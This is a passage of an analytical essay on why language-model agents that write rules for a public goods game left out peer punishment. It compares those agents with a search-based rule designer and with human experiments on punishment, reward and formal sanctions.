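| 1.5 | Evolved | 0.472 | 98% | About 0 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.422 | Unknown | 58 |
| 1.0 | Deliberated | 0.465 | Unknown | 11 |
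| 1.0 | Evolved | 0.475 | Unknown | About 0 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 1% | 72 |
| 0.75 | Deliberated | 0.536 | 35% | 16 |
| 0.75 | Evolved | 0.477 | 99% | About 0 |

The only groups with a rule to punish were the ones that hardly punished. Successful deterrence could explain this, but so could simple obedience to the first rule. In the evolved run with the lowest productivity, 0.721, players seem to have withheld about 200 tokens, yet the score shows no sign of punishment, though rounding could hide up to about 15 tokens. The agents may therefore have rarely enforced the rule even when somebody broke it.

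More surprisingly, agents in the groups without rules spent 45 tokens a game on punishment at the standard multiplier, though nothing obliged them to punish. That is about one token for every four turns a player took.

The players were probably not punishing to enforce cooperation. At a multiplier of 0.75 the pot shrank, so the right choice was to contribute nothing. The groups without rules contributed almost nothing at that setting, but they punished more than at any other. They more likely punished out of rivalry, because the overseer removed the poorest player. One could check the archived action logs to see whom the players targeted and whether they did it just before a removal.

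### When contributing destroys value

At a multiplier of 0.75, each token in the pot turns into three quarters of a token, so a group does best, scoring 0.6, if nobody contributes. The evolved code, which had previously been the best rule set, still required everyone to contribute 10 tokens and to punish those who didn't. Its groups obeyed and did worst, scoring 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the deliberating groups and 0.513 for those without rules.

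The evolved score hardly changed, because full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75 whatever the multiplier. The other two conditions overtook it because their players put fewer tokens into a pot that returned less than it received. A mandatory punishment rule makes this kind of failure worse in principle, since the group must punish any member who notices that the rules no longer make sense and withholds tokens. A player who withheld 10 tokens here would gain 8.75 but lose 15 to punishment if everyone else obeyed.

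Deliberating groups contributed about 35% of their tokens both when the pot grew and when it shrank. These estimates do not support Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that deliberating agents, who could see the multiplier they were playing under, wrote rules that tracked the incentives. At a multiplier of 0.75, deliberating groups did better than groups without rules, even though they put more into the shrinking pot, because they wasted much less on punishment. At 1.0, where contributions cannot affect total wealth, their whole advantage came from punishing less.

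So writing rules together changed how the agents treated one another, in a direction that can't be inferred from the final rule texts. Perhaps agents who had voted for administrative penalties saw less need to act themselves. The relief funds and transfers, which no authority ever paid out, may also have sounded like protection against removal and so weakened the motive to attack a rival.

### What the search prompt told the model

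The search and the deliberating groups used the same model with very different instructions. The public goods search prompt describes the entire game, including that free riding is each player's best response, that full contribution is best for the group, and that a player can spend 1 to 3 tokens on punishment, each of which costs the target 3. A second prompt instructs a model that rates candidate rules to consider whether they help to resist free riding and whether punishment is "strategic rather than wasteful".

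The model in the search saw the punish action in a list of four available actions, under a heading about the game's rules, and had just read that free riding was the problem. The proposal form for deliberating agents contains none of this, so they had to think of the punish action on their own when they drafted rules.

The two roles differed in other ways. The search model learned how each version had performed and had 30 chances to improve it, while the deliberating agents got a summary of one continuing game and met at most four times. The agents also had to win a majority and would have to pay for any punishment they made compulsory, whereas the search model had no tokens to lose.

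The experiment introduced all these differences at once, so any of them could explain the result. The prompt is the simplest explanation. Rehm treats the actions available to agents who write laws as an explicit part of the experimental design, along with voting and the checks a proposed law must pass. By that standard, a form that omits the punish action and a prompt that names it test different kinds of lawmaking.

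### Outside designers that wrote no punishment

An earlier search by Kumar and colleagues, from February 2026, gives some evidence that an outside position is not enough to produce peer punishment. If it were, peer punishment should also appear when models design rules for other games. They used GPT-OSS-120B in the gridworld, with the same weights in the score. Conflict was the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1, and an attack counted the same whether it was a crime or a response to one.

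That search started from a deliberately hostile code, under which agents were to attack or steal from the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. Agents following it killed one another, and the code scored zero. The first successful rewrite removed the conflict. Later versions had agents head for whatever their team lacked most, and at iteration 23 a rule to deposit needed resources at once raised the score to 0.577. The final code averaged 0.556 over ten games.

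That code had seven rules. Like its successor in the later paper, it allowed aggression only in response to an attack in the same turn, and the stated reason was to protect the score. It did not punish agents for contributing too little, but the overseer already removed the lowest contributor every ten turns, and a second penalty for the same offence would have used up turns and lost points. There was also little reason for the search to explore retaliation further, because a code called Aggressive Defender had escalated into full conflict and scored 0.05.

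The two gridworld codes share the same seven rule names, in the same order, and much of their wording. Niranjani and colleagues write that their search began with a blank rule set, while the February search began with the hostile one. If they reused the earlier code, only the public goods and trading rules were developed from a blank rule set.

Kumar and colleagues also asked Claude 4.5 Opus, an assistant model from Anthropic, to design a code of rules for a gridworld in one attempt. Their prompt listed attack and theft among the available actions and explained the overseer. Claude wrote five rules, none of them a sanction. One prohibited attacking or stealing unless absolutely necessary, because this wastes turns that agents could spend gathering. The printed prompt does not contain the score formula, so Claude was not simply avoiding the conflict penalty. Its code scored 0.332, better than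 a human-written code based on being helpful, harmless and honest, which scored 0.249.

Claude designed from outside, had hostile actions on the list and still preferred restraint. Assistant training may have made it avoid harm, but the game's rules could also explain its choice. Attacks had only a 25% chance of success and could kill the target, which made them a poor way to correct a lazy teammate. Punishment in the public goods game takes fewer resources and is more proportionate.

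A later public goods experiment does not show that searches discover punishment, because the researchers wrote the punishment rule themselves. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B evolve rules for two opposing factions, cooperators and free riders. The starting code had cooperators punish anyone who contributed less than 10% for two rounds or more. The researchers also counted free riding within a faction as conflict instead of punishment. Both factions ended with scores of about 0.78.

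One variant of the same experiment better tests whether the model resists writing harmful rules. The researchers rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, and started them with rules to contribute nothing and punish only cooperators. GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the free riders' code over 30 generations. In the 21 generations that produced valid results, the cooperators' score stayed near 0.2, so the model did not soften the code enough to let them recover.

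When asked for purely hostile rules in the gridworld, the model gradually brought back productive ones, and by the end the hostile faction was much less effective. Kumar, Singh and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model's preference for productive actions was partly responsible. Noise in the scores also contributed, since the drift stopped when each version played five games instead of two. The preference could come from assistant training, or from text about how teams usually work in the base model's training data.

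### One model in two roles

In the evolved public goods rule, GPT-OSS-120B ordered members to hurt a free rider at their own expense, although it hadn't been asked for punishment specifically. Assistant training had therefore not removed the ability to write such a rule or made the model refuse. Its agents also punished one another freely during play. A general unwillingness to punish, or to write punishment into a rule, therefore can't explain the thirty deliberated codes.

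This counts against the simplest version of the training hypothesis, in which a harmless assistant avoids peer punishment wherever it writes rules. A weaker version is still possible, in which training might make the model less likely to think of punishment unprompted, or more considerate towards agents it regards as fellow members. Either effect could disappear when the model designs from outside and reads a list of actions that includes punishing. Assistant training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model that follows them closely will write about elimination when the form has a question about it, and about free riding when the prompt describes it.

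The comparison can't separate these possibilities because both roles used the same trained model. It shows that something other than training made the difference between the two codes, but not how a base model would have behaved in either role. Testing a designer that was not trained as an assistant would help answer that question.

The researchers' explanation, that membership makes a group reluctant to punish, also remains possible. Yet people who design rules for a public goods game do not reliably settle on peer punishment. In an experiment by Rockenbach and Wolff (2016), participants wrote rules on four occasions, and many started with centralized punishment and later abandoned it. The outside model may have written peer punishment mainly because its prompt listed punishment as an available action. Researchers could easily check this by deleting the punish action from the search prompt,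 leaving it in the players' instructions, and running the search again several times.

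## What happens when people can punish each other

The deliberating agents left out peer punishment, and whether that was a mistake depends on how it affects a group. Economists have studied this in people for more than 25 years and found that players who can punish one another usually contribute more, but the group often ends up with less money.

### Contributions with and without punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students at the University of Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and earned 0.4 tokens for every token anyone in the group put in the pot, a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. In two of the five sessions, the groups stayed the same. In the other three, a computer drew new groups each round, so a player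 who punished somebody would probably not benefit from that person's better behavior later.

In the punishment stage, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points cost progressively more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

Selfish players would never pay for this. In the last round there is no future cooperation to gain, so nobody punishes. Everyone can foresee that, which makes the threat empty in the round before, and so on back to the first round. On this reasoning the punishment stage should change nothing, and contributions should be zero with or without it. The students behaved very differently (contributions are out of 20 tokens):

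| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. The threat alone raised contributions. Six of the fixed groups played the ten rounds without punishment first, and their contributions jumped as soon as the punishment stage was announced, before anyone had used it.

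Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the other three received 6.8 punishment points and so lost about two thirds of the round's earnings. The targets seem to have understood why, since players in fixed groups who were punished after giving less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. In changing groups, they gave more in 78% of cases, even though the punisher had almost no chance of benefiting.

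Researchers call this altruistic punishment, because the punisher pays and others benefit. Anger seems to drive it. An earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), reports that free riding provokes strong negative emotions in people who cooperate, and that these are stronger the further somebody falls below the group's standard. It also explains that the instructions avoided loaded language by calling the pot a "project" and saying that players "assigned points". GPT-OSS-120B's agents, by contrast, read about a "punish" action. If assistant training makes a model tend to avoid harm, the word itself might make the model less likely to choose that action, so a fair comparison with people would need to give both the same neutral wording.

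### Punishing people who contributed

The Zurich players occasionally punished members who had given more than the average. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this behavior is common in some parts of the world. They ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, choosing students of similar age and social background so that the groups would be comparable.

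The basic game was the same as in Zurich, with fixed groups of four, 20 tokens a round, a return of 0.4 and ten rounds in each condition, but the price of punishment was simpler. A player could assign up to ten points to each other member. Each point cost the player one token and took three from the target, the same rate as in Niranjani and colleagues' game. Players did not learn who had punished them.

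The researchers counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed as much as the punisher or more, and as punishment of free riding if the target had contributed less. This definition ignores motives, so somebody who gave 10 tokens and punished a member who gave 12, hoping that both would give 20 next time, would count as punishing antisocially.

The cities differed much more in how harshly players punished members who had given as much as they had, or more, than in how harshly they punished free riders. This antisocial punishment was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, and in some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing a member who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had, and very little on anyone who had matched them.

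The average contributions, again out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
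| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Contributions rose by a statistically detectable amount in 11 of the 16 cities. The most cooperative city gave slightly more than twice as much as the least cooperative without punishment, and more than three times as much with it.

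Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Among groups in the same city, contributions were also about 1.3 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment. But antisocial punishment can't fully explain the lower contributions, because players in the cities where it later became common already gave less in the first round, before anybody had punished anyone.

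Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. A free rider who loses tokens doesn't know who took them, but can guess that it was one of the high contributors. Across all the cities, players did more antisocial punishment after others had punished them in the previous round, although the effect was clear in only seven cities when each was analyzed separately. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including dislike of do-gooders and a wish to earn more than the others. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, so punishing anybody improves the punisher's position relative to that person.

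The researchers also found that antisocial punishment was harsher in societies with weaker civic norms or a weaker rule of law, and each relationship held when the analysis included both. They measured civic norms with survey questions about how justifiable people considered tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. Their measure of the rule of law was an index covering confidence in the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. Stronger civic norms also went with harsher punishment of free riders.

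These are correlations among students from 16 places, so they can't show that weak courts cause people to punish cooperators. Other national characteristics fit the data about as well. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes Herbert Gintis's attempt to link low antisocial punishment to democracy, and cites China as an exception.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment and formal law complement each other, and that the damage from antisocial punishment is another reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state. The deliberating agents also left their penalties to an authority. That would be reasonable in a society with working courts, but not in a simulation without any.

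### Why the group can end up poorer

In the 16-city game, each extra token in the pot makes the group 0.6 tokens richer, while each token spent on punishment makes it 4 tokens poorer, including the target's loss. Each punishment token therefore has to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens for the group to break even, or by eight with the multiplier of 1.5 that Niranjani and colleagues used.

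In Boston, the average player gave 8.7 tokens more per round when players could punish each other, which was worth 5.2 tokens. Each player there could have spent up to 1.3 tokens per round on punishment without ending up worse off. In Dnipropetrovsk, the extra contributions would have covered less than a twentieth of a token of such spending. According to National Geographic's *Winners don’t punish*, supplementary data from the study show that players in 13 of the 16 cities earned less on average when they could punish.

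Retaliation adds to the losses from punishment, and most of these experiments made it difficult by hiding who had punished whom. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don’t punish*, made retaliation easy. They had 104 people from Boston-area colleges play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each round. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3 in another version), or defect, taking 1 unit from the partner. In the main sessions, players could instead punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

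The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of all decisions in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43% to 60% in the other. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. The players who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version the five top earners never punished. When a partner defected, the successful players defected in return. In one published example, a player punished the same defector four times in a row without getting any cooperation, and the two players finished 10 and 9 units down. In another, both players punished each other repeatedly and lost 20 and 14 units.

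Pairs are a special case, however, because a player who stops cooperating hurts only the offender. *When Punishment Pays* argues that pairs therefore don't need a separate punishment, though one can be needed in a larger group. The experiment also made players choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas most public goods games let them do both in the same round. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) got a similar result in another two-player game, in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Also punishing them did not help, and sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate. These results are a good argument against punishment between two partners, but a weaker one against it in a group of six.

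Punishment can also keep people contributing when it doesn't help the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), contributions brought the group no gain. In one version, players gave an average of 5.6 units a round when they could punish each other and 1.6 when they couldn't. In the other, they gave 3.4 and 0.7. High contributors did most of the punishing, usually of low contributors. The evolved rule also kept people contributing when the multiplier fell to 0.75.

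### Gains that take time

Much of the cost of punishment comes early, while players are learning that others will punish them. In Zurich, groups earned less at first with punishment than without it. Groups with fixed membership earned more with punishment from the fourth round on and finished about 20% ahead. Groups with changing membership earned more only in the last two rounds and finished about 10% ahead. Part of the gain arose because contributions fell in the rounds without punishment, which lowered the earnings used for comparison.

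Ten rounds may therefore be too few to judge punishment fairly. Gächter, Renner and Sefton extended the game to 50 rounds with fixed groups, and both cooperation and earnings were higher with punishment than without. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter attributes this to free riders learning that there are punishers in the group, after which players rarely need to carry out the threat. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* adds that this good behavior broke down at the end, when some players risked free riding and others punished without fear of the consequences.

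Engelmann and Nikiforakis object that the experiment restricted the punishment strategies available to players. This matters because retaliation is one of the main reasons to expect punishment to fail outside the laboratory. A player who can't identify a punisher can't easily retaliate, but office colleagues or villagers sharing a well usually know who complained about them. So the 50-round result shows that punishment can benefit a lasting group, but a group whose members can retaliate may do worse.

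The language model agents' game was long enough for early punishment to be worthwhile, but a member who took a loss to establish the threat of punishment might not benefit from the cooperation that followed, because the overseer could remove that member first.

### 360 versions of the game

Experiments differ in group size, length, the price of punishing and much else, so when two of them disagree it is hard to tell why. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, testing 360 conditions on 7,100 people recruited online. The conditions came in pairs that were identical except that players could punish each other in only one of them.

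Groups of 2 to 20 members played for 1 to 30 rounds. The researchers also varied the return on contributions, the price and strength of punishment, and whether players could chat, reward one another or see each other's earnings. In the first wave, they ran 320 conditions, mostly once each, to cover as many kinds of game as possible. In the second, they ran 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each to check whether the patterns from the first wave held.

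To compare such different games, they used a measure called normalized efficiency:

normalized efficiency = (E − D) / (F − D)

*E* is what the group earned, *D* is what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and *F* is what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything. *D* and *F* assume no punishment or reward. A group scores 0 if it earns *D* and 1 if it earns *F*. The score falls below 0 if punishment destroys more than cooperation creates.

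Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. But on average it lowered efficiency, from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop was only marginally significant.

These averages cover large differences between games. In the second wave, the worst result for punishment was a fall in efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 (44%), and the best was a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 (29%). The first wave had a similar range, with a best result of a 43% rise. The true range is probably narrower, because the best and worst of 20 noisy estimates are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that a little over a third of the variation between conditions reflects real differences in the effect, and the rest is sampling error. Even so, the differences were large enough for a statistical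 model to predict some of them in advance.

The researchers trained the model on the first wave, then used it to predict how efficient the groups with punishment would be in the second, given each game's features and the result without punishment. The model's predictions explained 53% of the variation. The researchers gave the same task to 53 experts and 500 laypeople. The average expert forecast explained 2% and the average lay forecast 5%, little better than giving the same answer for every game. No individual beat the model. The size of the model's lead over the experts is uncertain because there were only 20 games to predict, but there is no sign that expertise helped.

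The model's predictions depended on these features:

| Feature of the game | Effect on how well punishment worked |
|---|---|
| Players can chat | Better; by far the most useful predictor |
| Players can also reward one another | Better |
| Higher return on contributions | Slightly better |
| More rounds | Better only if players can chat, and less so if they can see one another's earnings |
| Tokens start in the pot and players withdraw them | Better if players can withdraw any amount, worse if they must take all or nothing |
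| Stronger punishment for the price | Almost no difference |

Chat was more than three times as useful for prediction as any other feature. It may let a group agree on what members owe and who deserves punishment, which would reduce retaliation and excessive punishment, but the experiment did not test why chat matters. Punishment strength had almost no effect, which is surprising because researchers have given it a lot of attention. Alsobay and colleagues warn that the model's estimate of this effect may reflect quirks of the first wave, so the result does not show that a weak fine works as well as a strong one.

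The earlier estimates of contributions and punishment at a multiplier of 1.5 give groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents without rules a normalized efficiency of about −0.08, which means they would have been slightly better off if none of them had ever contributed or punished. Deliberating groups of agents scored about 0.23, while human groups that could punish averaged 0.63 in one wave and 0.68 in the other. The agents' overseer gave them a reason to harm one another that the people didn't have, but the gap is wide enough to make it doubtful that human results transfer directly to these agents.

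### When leaving out punishment is a mistake

A rule-writer who never considers peer punishment could be leaving out something valuable if the group will last and its members can talk, reward one another and agree on what each of them owes. Leaving punishment out is safer for strangers who meet briefly and can't talk, and it is also sensible in a group with a history of feuds or where contributions may turn out to be worthless.

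The public goods game that GPT-OSS-120B's agents played had some conditions that favor punishment and some that don't. In its favor, the game was long, the groups were fixed, and players could evidently communicate, since the evolved code told them to announce their contributions. Against it, players could see one another's wealth, had no special action for rewarding anyone, and moved closer to elimination if they punished alone. A careful economist might have advised for or against peer punishment, so leaving it out of the codes isn't clearly an error, and certainly not one that needs assistant training to explain it.

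Punishment raised contributions in both waves of the large experiment but lowered average earnings. A rule-writer who wants high contributions therefore has more reason to include punishment than one who wants members to earn more.

The human experiments compare groups that can punish with groups that can't, whereas the deliberating agents could not remove the punish action, whatever rules they wrote. Because their rules left it out, each player could decide whom to punish and how much. Players in Muscat and Athens had the same freedom and used it to punish cooperators. A rule-writer who disliked punishment could have banned it, or allowed it only against members who had given less than the agreed amount. A general aversion to harm would seem to favor a ban, but none of the three printed codes contains one, which suggests that the agents overlooked the punish action.

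A single rule set is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially when experts can't predict where punishment will help. A better test would have the same model write rules for many versions of the game, including some where punishment raised people's earnings and some where it lowered them. A competent rule-writer would include peer punishment more often where it raised earnings. If the model left it out of both kinds, even with the punish action described in neutral words, that would be much stronger evidence of avoidance.

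## What people choose when they set the rules themselves

In the human experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether a group could punish its members. The agents in the thirty runs chose their own rules, so a fairer comparison is with experiments that let people vote on sanctions, move between groups with different rules or write rules from scratch. People in these experiments often avoided punishment at first, much as the agents did. In groups that lasted, many changed their minds after encountering free riders.

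### Moving to the group that punishes

One of these experiments, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, appeared in *Science* in 2006 and forms the first chapter of Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007). In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants each chose between two institutions, received 20 tokens and played a public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend a token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one. The other institution had neither punishment nor rewards. After every round, all participants saw how everyone in both institutions had done.

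Only 36.9% of participants chose the sanctioning institution in the first round, and avoiding it seemed to be the better choice in that round. Its members earned 38.1 tokens on average, against 44.4 in the sanction-free institution. Free riders, who gave 5 tokens or fewer, earned 30.2 after punishment in the sanctioning institution and 49.7 in the sanction-free one.

More people therefore tried free riding without sanctions in the second round, and the shared pot they depended on shrank. From the fifth round on, members who gave at least 15 tokens in the sanctioning institution earned more than free riders outside it, so people moved there. In the last round 92.9% of participants chose the sanctioning institution and gave 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average, while the few who remained outside gave nothing.

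This was possible because about 13% of participants joined the sanctioning institution at once, contributed heavily and punished people who didn't, at a considerable loss to themselves. Four in five newcomers gave more on arrival than they had in the round before, and more than a quarter went from giving nothing to giving everything. Self-interest can explain these increases, but not why 63% of newcomers also started punishing immediately, since they would have earned more by leaving that to others. The researchers think newcomers copied the members around them.

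Six copies of one language model may not contain a determined minority of this kind. The agents also couldn't observe a second group, so they could see their own contributions falling without learning that stricter rules worked better elsewhere. In another chapter, Gürerk reports that people who had read the results of earlier sessions were less reluctant to join a punishing community and reached full cooperation sooner.

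### Votes on whom to punish

People who move to a sanctioning institution accept whatever punishment its members hand out. In *Who to punish?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) let groups limit who could be punished. Forty groups of four students played 30 rounds, and each student received 10 experimental dollars per round. Every few rounds, the members voted separately on whether to allow punishment of people who had contributed less than the group's average, exactly the average, or more than the average. A tied vote counted as a vote against allowing it.

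Half of the groups played three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment before their first vote. The other half voted before they had played at all. The working paper, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), gives these totals:

| Rule that the group adopted | Number of votes |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 56 |
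| Punishment of below-average contributors only | 98 |
| Punishment of below-average and average contributors | 4 |
| Punishment of average contributors only | 2 |
| Any rule allowing punishment of above-average contributors | 0 |

About 17% of individual votes were for punishing high contributors, but the people who voted this way were never a majority in their group. People who gave less than the rest of their group were somewhat more likely to vote this way, although the evidence for this is weak. There is stronger evidence that high contributors tended to vote for punishing low contributors.

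The groups were cautious at first. Of the 20 that had already tried unrestricted punishment, 10 banned all punishment in their first vote. Of the 20 that voted before playing, 17 switched at some point from a complete ban to allowing punishment of low contributors. By the final vote, nearly all groups in both sets allowed punishment of low contributors. Before each new vote, the researchers told participants which rules the groups in their session had chosen and how much those groups had contributed and earned, so here too people could compare the results of different rules.

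The restricted rule, which allowed punishment of low contributors only, also worked best. Groups were more efficient under it than they had been with unrestricted punishment or with none. Unrestricted punishment did no better than a ban, and did worse in one comparison. Without punishment, a member who gives less than another always finishes the round with more money. Ertan and colleagues found that this happened in 72% of cases with unrestricted punishment and in 35% with the restricted rule.

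The two games have opposite defaults. In this experiment, a human group that could not agree on a kind of punishment went without that kind, while GPT-OSS-120B's agents had unrestricted punishment unless their rules limited it. No human group chose unrestricted punishment in 160 votes. A clause asking members to punish only those who had given less than the average would not have required anyone to spend tokens, so reluctance to spend them on enforcement can't explain why the printed public goods code has no such clause.

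### Reward as the popular choice

People who can choose between reward and punishment usually prefer rewards. In *Choosing the carrot or the stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2008), groups of four voted once, before playing ten rounds, on whether members could punish one another, reward one another or do neither. Each token spent on punishing or rewarding another member took one token from that member or gave them one in a weak version, and three in a strong version.

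Voting cost 10 tokens, 5% of what a player would receive over the whole game, and people who didn't pay had to accept the result. The voters repeated the ballot until they agreed unanimously. Most groups managed this within four ballots, but one needed 103 before it settled on doing neither. The groups chose as follows:

| Version | Neither | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (40 groups) | 25 | 10 | 5 |
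| Strong (20 groups) | 3 | 17 | 0 |

The published version, *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?* (2010), concludes that groups typically vote for reward although punishment sustains cooperation better. Whether that vote was a mistake depends on whether the groups wanted cooperation or earnings. Sutter and colleagues also imposed each arrangement on other groups. In the strong version, groups that could punish contributed 12.1 of their 20 tokens and groups that could reward contributed 11.2, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rewarding groups earned 29.4 tokens a round and the punishing groups 24.8, because each token spent on a strong reward creates two new ones. The 17 groups that voted for strong reward therefore chose the option with the highest earnings.

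In the weak version, more groups may have benefited from choosing punishment. The five groups that chose it gave an average of 16.1 tokens, against 8.5 in groups that chose reward and 5.5 in groups that chose neither. They also earned about 15% more than the groups with rewards. However, five groups that wanted punishment are an unusual sample, and groups on which the researchers imposed the same weak punishment gave only 8.8 tokens. Sutter and colleagues suggest that a vote for an instrument signals to the others that somebody intends to use it. Some participants seem to have recognized the benefits of punishment, since 27 of the 47 non-voters in the weak version who said they would vote next time would have chosen it.

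Ten-round experiments also make rewards look more effective than they are over longer periods. In the longer experiments in Gürerk's thesis, contributions in a community that could only reward its members started fairly high and then declined, while a community that could only punish did as well as the original sanctioning institution. People rewarded members who were already cooperating, which gave free riders little reason to change. In the thesis's last chapter, each team had a leader who could choose between rewards and punishment. Almost all leaders began with rewards, but most ended up using punishment, and teams whose leaders stayed with rewards stopped cooperating entirely.

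The agents' choice of mentors, bonuses and relief funds therefore looks ordinary for a new group. Undergraduates in Innsbruck also preferred the gentler tool, so this preference is not unique to assistant-trained models.

### Experience that turned people against punishment

Experience doesn't always make people favor sanctions. Sutter and colleagues describe an experiment by Botelho and others in which participants played with changing partners, both with and without punishment, and then voted on the rules for a final round with higher stakes. Almost none of the groups chose punishment, which made sense because participants had earned less with it.

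Rockenbach and Wolff come closest to giving people the blank rule set that the agents had. Their participants could write any rules that kept the game a dilemma, and their pay depended on how well they did as rule makers. Many began with punishment but relied on it less in the rules they wrote later.

Together with the experiments in which people adopted punishment, these results suggest that people learn what earns them more in their situation. Members in the games of Gürerk and Ertan had many rounds to recover the early cost of punishing, while Botelho's voters had one round left. The agents' public goods game lasted 40 rounds with no new members, so it is closer to the games in which people adopted punishment, except that the overseer kept removing players.

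### An authority at a price

All but one of the thirty deliberated codes left penalties to an authority. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, tested how much people will pay for such an authority. Before each of the game's six phases, participants voted to choose between two of three options: peer punishment, no sanctions and a formal scheme. The formal scheme automatically fined members for each token they kept and charged every member a fixed fee, even if nobody broke the rules.

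Such a fine deters a selfish member if it is larger than what the member gains by keeping a token. That gain is one token minus the member's own return from contributing it:

deterrent fine per token > 1 − (*m* / *N*)

Here *m* is the multiplier and *N* the number of members. In the agents' game, with a multiplier of 1.5 and six players, the fine has to exceed 0.75 tokens for every token withheld, or 7.5 for a player who keeps all 10. The 5% penalties the agents often wrote would reach that amount only for a player who owned at least 150 tokens. Lawmakers have sometimes set much harsher penalties. Markussen and colleagues quote a seventh-century English code that made people who failed to pay their church dues forfeit sixty shillings and pay the dues twelve times over.

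The researchers set the fixed charge at either 10% or 40% of what the group could gain by cooperating fully. A selfish and rational group should accept a deterrent scheme at either price, because it would still gain overall. Most groups did so at 10%, but at 40% most preferred to punish one another. Participants were reluctant to allow peer punishment in early votes, but it became more popular as they gained experience. In their last vote, a substantial number of groups chose it even when the alternative was a cheap and deterrent formal scheme. According to the abstract of the published version, people chose peer punishment "surprisingly often" and succeeded with it.

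Cost seems to matter just as much when people design the fines themselves. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) found in *State or Nature?* that formal schemes that voters designed were popular and efficient when there was no charge for setting them up.

People prefer an authority partly because of cost and partly because it tends to punish the right person. Markussen and colleagues found that participants who had been punished undeservedly were more likely to vote for formal sanctions over peer punishment. In a later experiment by Fehr and a co-author, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided whom to punish.

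On paper, the agents gave themselves an authority that cost nothing and never made a mistake. People also prefer a formal authority to peer punishment when it costs nothing. But the formal schemes in the experiments with people actually took the money, whereas no overseer collected a fine in any of the agents' thirty runs. If the agents had understood this, they would have been choosing between peer punishment and no sanctions. People who faced that choice in lasting groups mostly ended up with peer punishment.

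The design of the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues makes it hard to judge whether humans prefer central punishment, although the paper's title says they do. Players in groups of five could each contribute 50 cents or nothing to a pot, or leave the game for a small fixed income. Before learning who had contributed, each player could pay 50 cents for what the instructions called the police, who took €1 from every free rider for each player who had paid. Afterwards, players could punish free riders themselves at the same rate.

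For the first ten rounds, players who contributed but didn't pay for punishment faced no penalty. People made little use of either the police or peer punishment, although they used the police slightly more. The researchers then added a rule that gave these players the same fine as free riders. Support for the police rose sharply, with a majority of players paying for them in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero.

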